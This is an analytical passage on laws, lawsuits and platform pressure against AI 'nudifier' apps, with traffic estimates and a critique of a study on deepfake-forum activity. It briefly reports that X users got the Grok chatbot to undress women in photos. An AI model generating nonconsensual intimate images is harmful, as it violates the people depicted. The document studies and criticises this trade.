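Governments are starting to ban the tools themselves, but none of the main laws clearly requires a payment, login or content delivery company to drop a nudifier. The EU's ban on AI systems designed to generate nonconsensual intimate material was due to apply from 2 December 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *EU Women Politicians Targeted by Sick AI 'Nudifier' Apps* (2026). In the UK, the Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to supply a nudification tool. ISD warns that the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover app stores and that it is unclear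 whether Ofcom could use its powers under the act against payment intermediaries. Australia announced in September 2025 that it would ban nudifiers, but eSafety still described this as an intention in June 2026. Australia's existing codes go furthest towards binding outside companies, because they also cover app stores and search engines. Since 19 May 2026, the US federal Take It Down Act has required covered platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but it applies to sites that host users' content or publish such images. A nudifier that only sends a picture to its customer may fall outside that duty, and so may the companies that serve it.

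There is no good evidence that Indicator's investigation caused any of these laws. *Exposing nudifier and undress apps* takes credit for the removal of thousands of advertisements and for a role in Meta's decision to sue, but not for legislation. Lawmakers also had a much more public scandal to respond to in January 2026, when X users were getting the platform's chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos.

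One of the most important US cases also began before the investigation, in August 2024, when San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudifiers. The case later grew to cover 22. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* that two defendants had settled and 11 sites had shut down, "at least in California". After 18 months, the city was still trying to serve legal papers on one defendant. Chiu also wants more action from the technology companies that help the trade. That could be quicker than suing operators one at a time.

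### Traffic after July 2025

In October 2025, ten of the leading nudifiers had more than 10 million visits combined, 4% more than six months earlier. Indicator also found that the main address of Clothoff, one of the best-known services, had 1.98 million visits, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

If Clothoff was one of the ten, the other nine probably lost around 600,000 visits in total, or 7%, because Clothoff gained roughly a million visits while the whole group gained only about 400,000. This estimate is rough because the earlier Clothoff figure is a six-month average and the group figure seems to be for a single month. But it suggests that many visits can shift between sites while overall traffic stays steady.

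The 4% could also overstate growth. If Indicator picked the ten sites because they were popular in October, it would have left out any that were popular in April but then lost most of their visitors. The figure is still the best comparison available because it follows the same sites over time.

In ISD's 2026 study, 181 sites together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. That is 117% more than Indicator's original figure of 18.5 million, published less than a year earlier, but the two totals don't measure the same thing, so the difference can't be read as growth.

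ISD's wider definition covered more sites and included general editing tools, many of whose visitors may never have made a fake nude. The two totals may also use different units. If Indicator counted visits, ISD's count of unique visitors would look too small in comparison.

Leaving out the busiest site in ISD's study reduces the apparent growth from 117% to about 68%. That site had more than 9 million unique visitors a month, about half of Indicator's total for 85 sites. Calculating a real growth rate would require data for the same list of sites, in the same unit and from the same supplier, at both dates. Nobody has published such data for 2025 and 2026.

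The later figures show that the sites kept a large audience after the investigation, but not whether it would have been larger without Indicator's work. The October 2025 traffic may have come before Google withdrew its login from 23 of the sites.

### Would customers go elsewhere?

Mantzarlis argues that making nudifiers harder to find and use will shrink the trade, even if some sites move elsewhere. He reasons that many customers act on impulse and some will give up if the site has disappeared from search results or their card doesn't work, and that an operator who loses enough customers may quit. An investigator interviewed in PBS's *Authorities struggle to stop AI tools generating nude images without consent* similarly said that people enter the trade for the money and will move on to something else if they stop making it.

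ISD's data on the ten busiest sites give a rough idea of how many visits each kind of obstacle could prevent. Between December 2025 and February 2026, about 25% of the sites' visits came from unpaid search results, 16% from links on other websites, under 4% from social media and under 3% from display advertising.

More than half of visits were direct, which usually means the visitor typed the address or used a bookmark. Removing a site from search results would do little to stop these visitors at first. The removal would matter more if the site also lost its domain name, because regular customers would then have to find the new address. Search engines and infrastructure companies would probably achieve more together than the sum of their separate efforts.

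Companies can make these tools harder to find when they want to. ISD easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores in March 2026, but the same searches returned none in June. Ads for nudifiers have been harder to eliminate. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in September, in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, that many of the ads came from repeat offenders who were easy to detect. Indicator had found more than 25,000 in 2025, but the lower 2026 count may not reflect a real decline, because both counts include only the ads its reporters found.

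The most detailed evidence against Mantzarlis's argument comes from forums where people share deepfakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) looked at three of these forums after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepFakes closed a week later. If the new law and the closure had scared people off, activity on the remaining forums should have fallen.

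Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without these events. For each deepfake section, they combined other pornography sections of the same forum into a mix whose activity had closely matched that section's before the events. They assumed the two would otherwise have continued to match, so they treated any gap between them over the next 23 weeks as the effect of the events.

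They then repeated the calculation for the other sections, as if the events had targeted those instead. If the effect is real, the deepfake section should stand out. The table shows the results. For two of the forums, it uses the labels that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro gave them to avoid sending visitors there.

| Forum section | Change in posts per week | Rank among sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
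| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The first three increases equal about a third of the average weekly posts in the 4chan section, half of those in Website A's section and a tenth of those in Website B's section. Website A also gained 111 newly active contributors a week. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved the activity around without reducing it.

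I think the study is good evidence that deepfake sharing didn't collapse, but weaker evidence that the two events caused the increases. 4chan could have ranked first of ten by chance one time in ten, and the whole site had been offline for 11 days shortly before the House vote. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, more than a month before either event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to new British rules.

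AI image tools were also getting better and easier to use throughout this period. That would increase posts in a deepfake section but not in, say, a section about vintage pornography, and the method would count the difference as an effect of the events.

The increase on Website A is also too large to attribute easily to people leaving MrDeepFakes. MrDeepFakes users had made 48,734 posts over about seven years, an average of around 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. MrDeepFakes may have been busier than average near the end, but much of the growth probably came from elsewhere.

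The study also didn't test the kind of pressure Mantzarlis has in mind, since nobody took away the forums' login or payment services. It measures posts on those forums rather than visits to nudifiers, and its data end in September 2025, eight months before US platforms had to start removing images on request.

Frustrated nudifier customers might turn to 4chan. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from a section of the site and found that 86% requested fake sexual images, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates. Volunteers often make these images for free. But the customer has to post the victim's photo publicly and hope that a stranger helps, which is much more trouble than using a nudifier, and some people would presumably not bother.

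Australia is a more direct test because the nudifiers themselves became unavailable there. In May 2026, eSafety reported that Australian traffic to the Argentina-based service had risen sharply over the previous six months, roughly the period since the three earlier sites withdrew. Some of those sites' customers had probably moved to it.

By March, the service was getting nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month, compared with about 100,000 for the three sites before they left. Even if all those visits came from the three sites' former customers, the service had replaced at most 40% of their traffic. This fits Mantzarlis's prediction that only some of the audience would move.

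The rest may not have stopped using nudifiers, though. They could have switched to smaller sites or Telegram bots, used a VPN to reach the old sites, or gone back when those reopened with age checks. Checking this would require eSafety to publish Australian traffic figures for all the nudifiers it can identify, from before and after the withdrawals. So far it has released figures only for the services it acted against.
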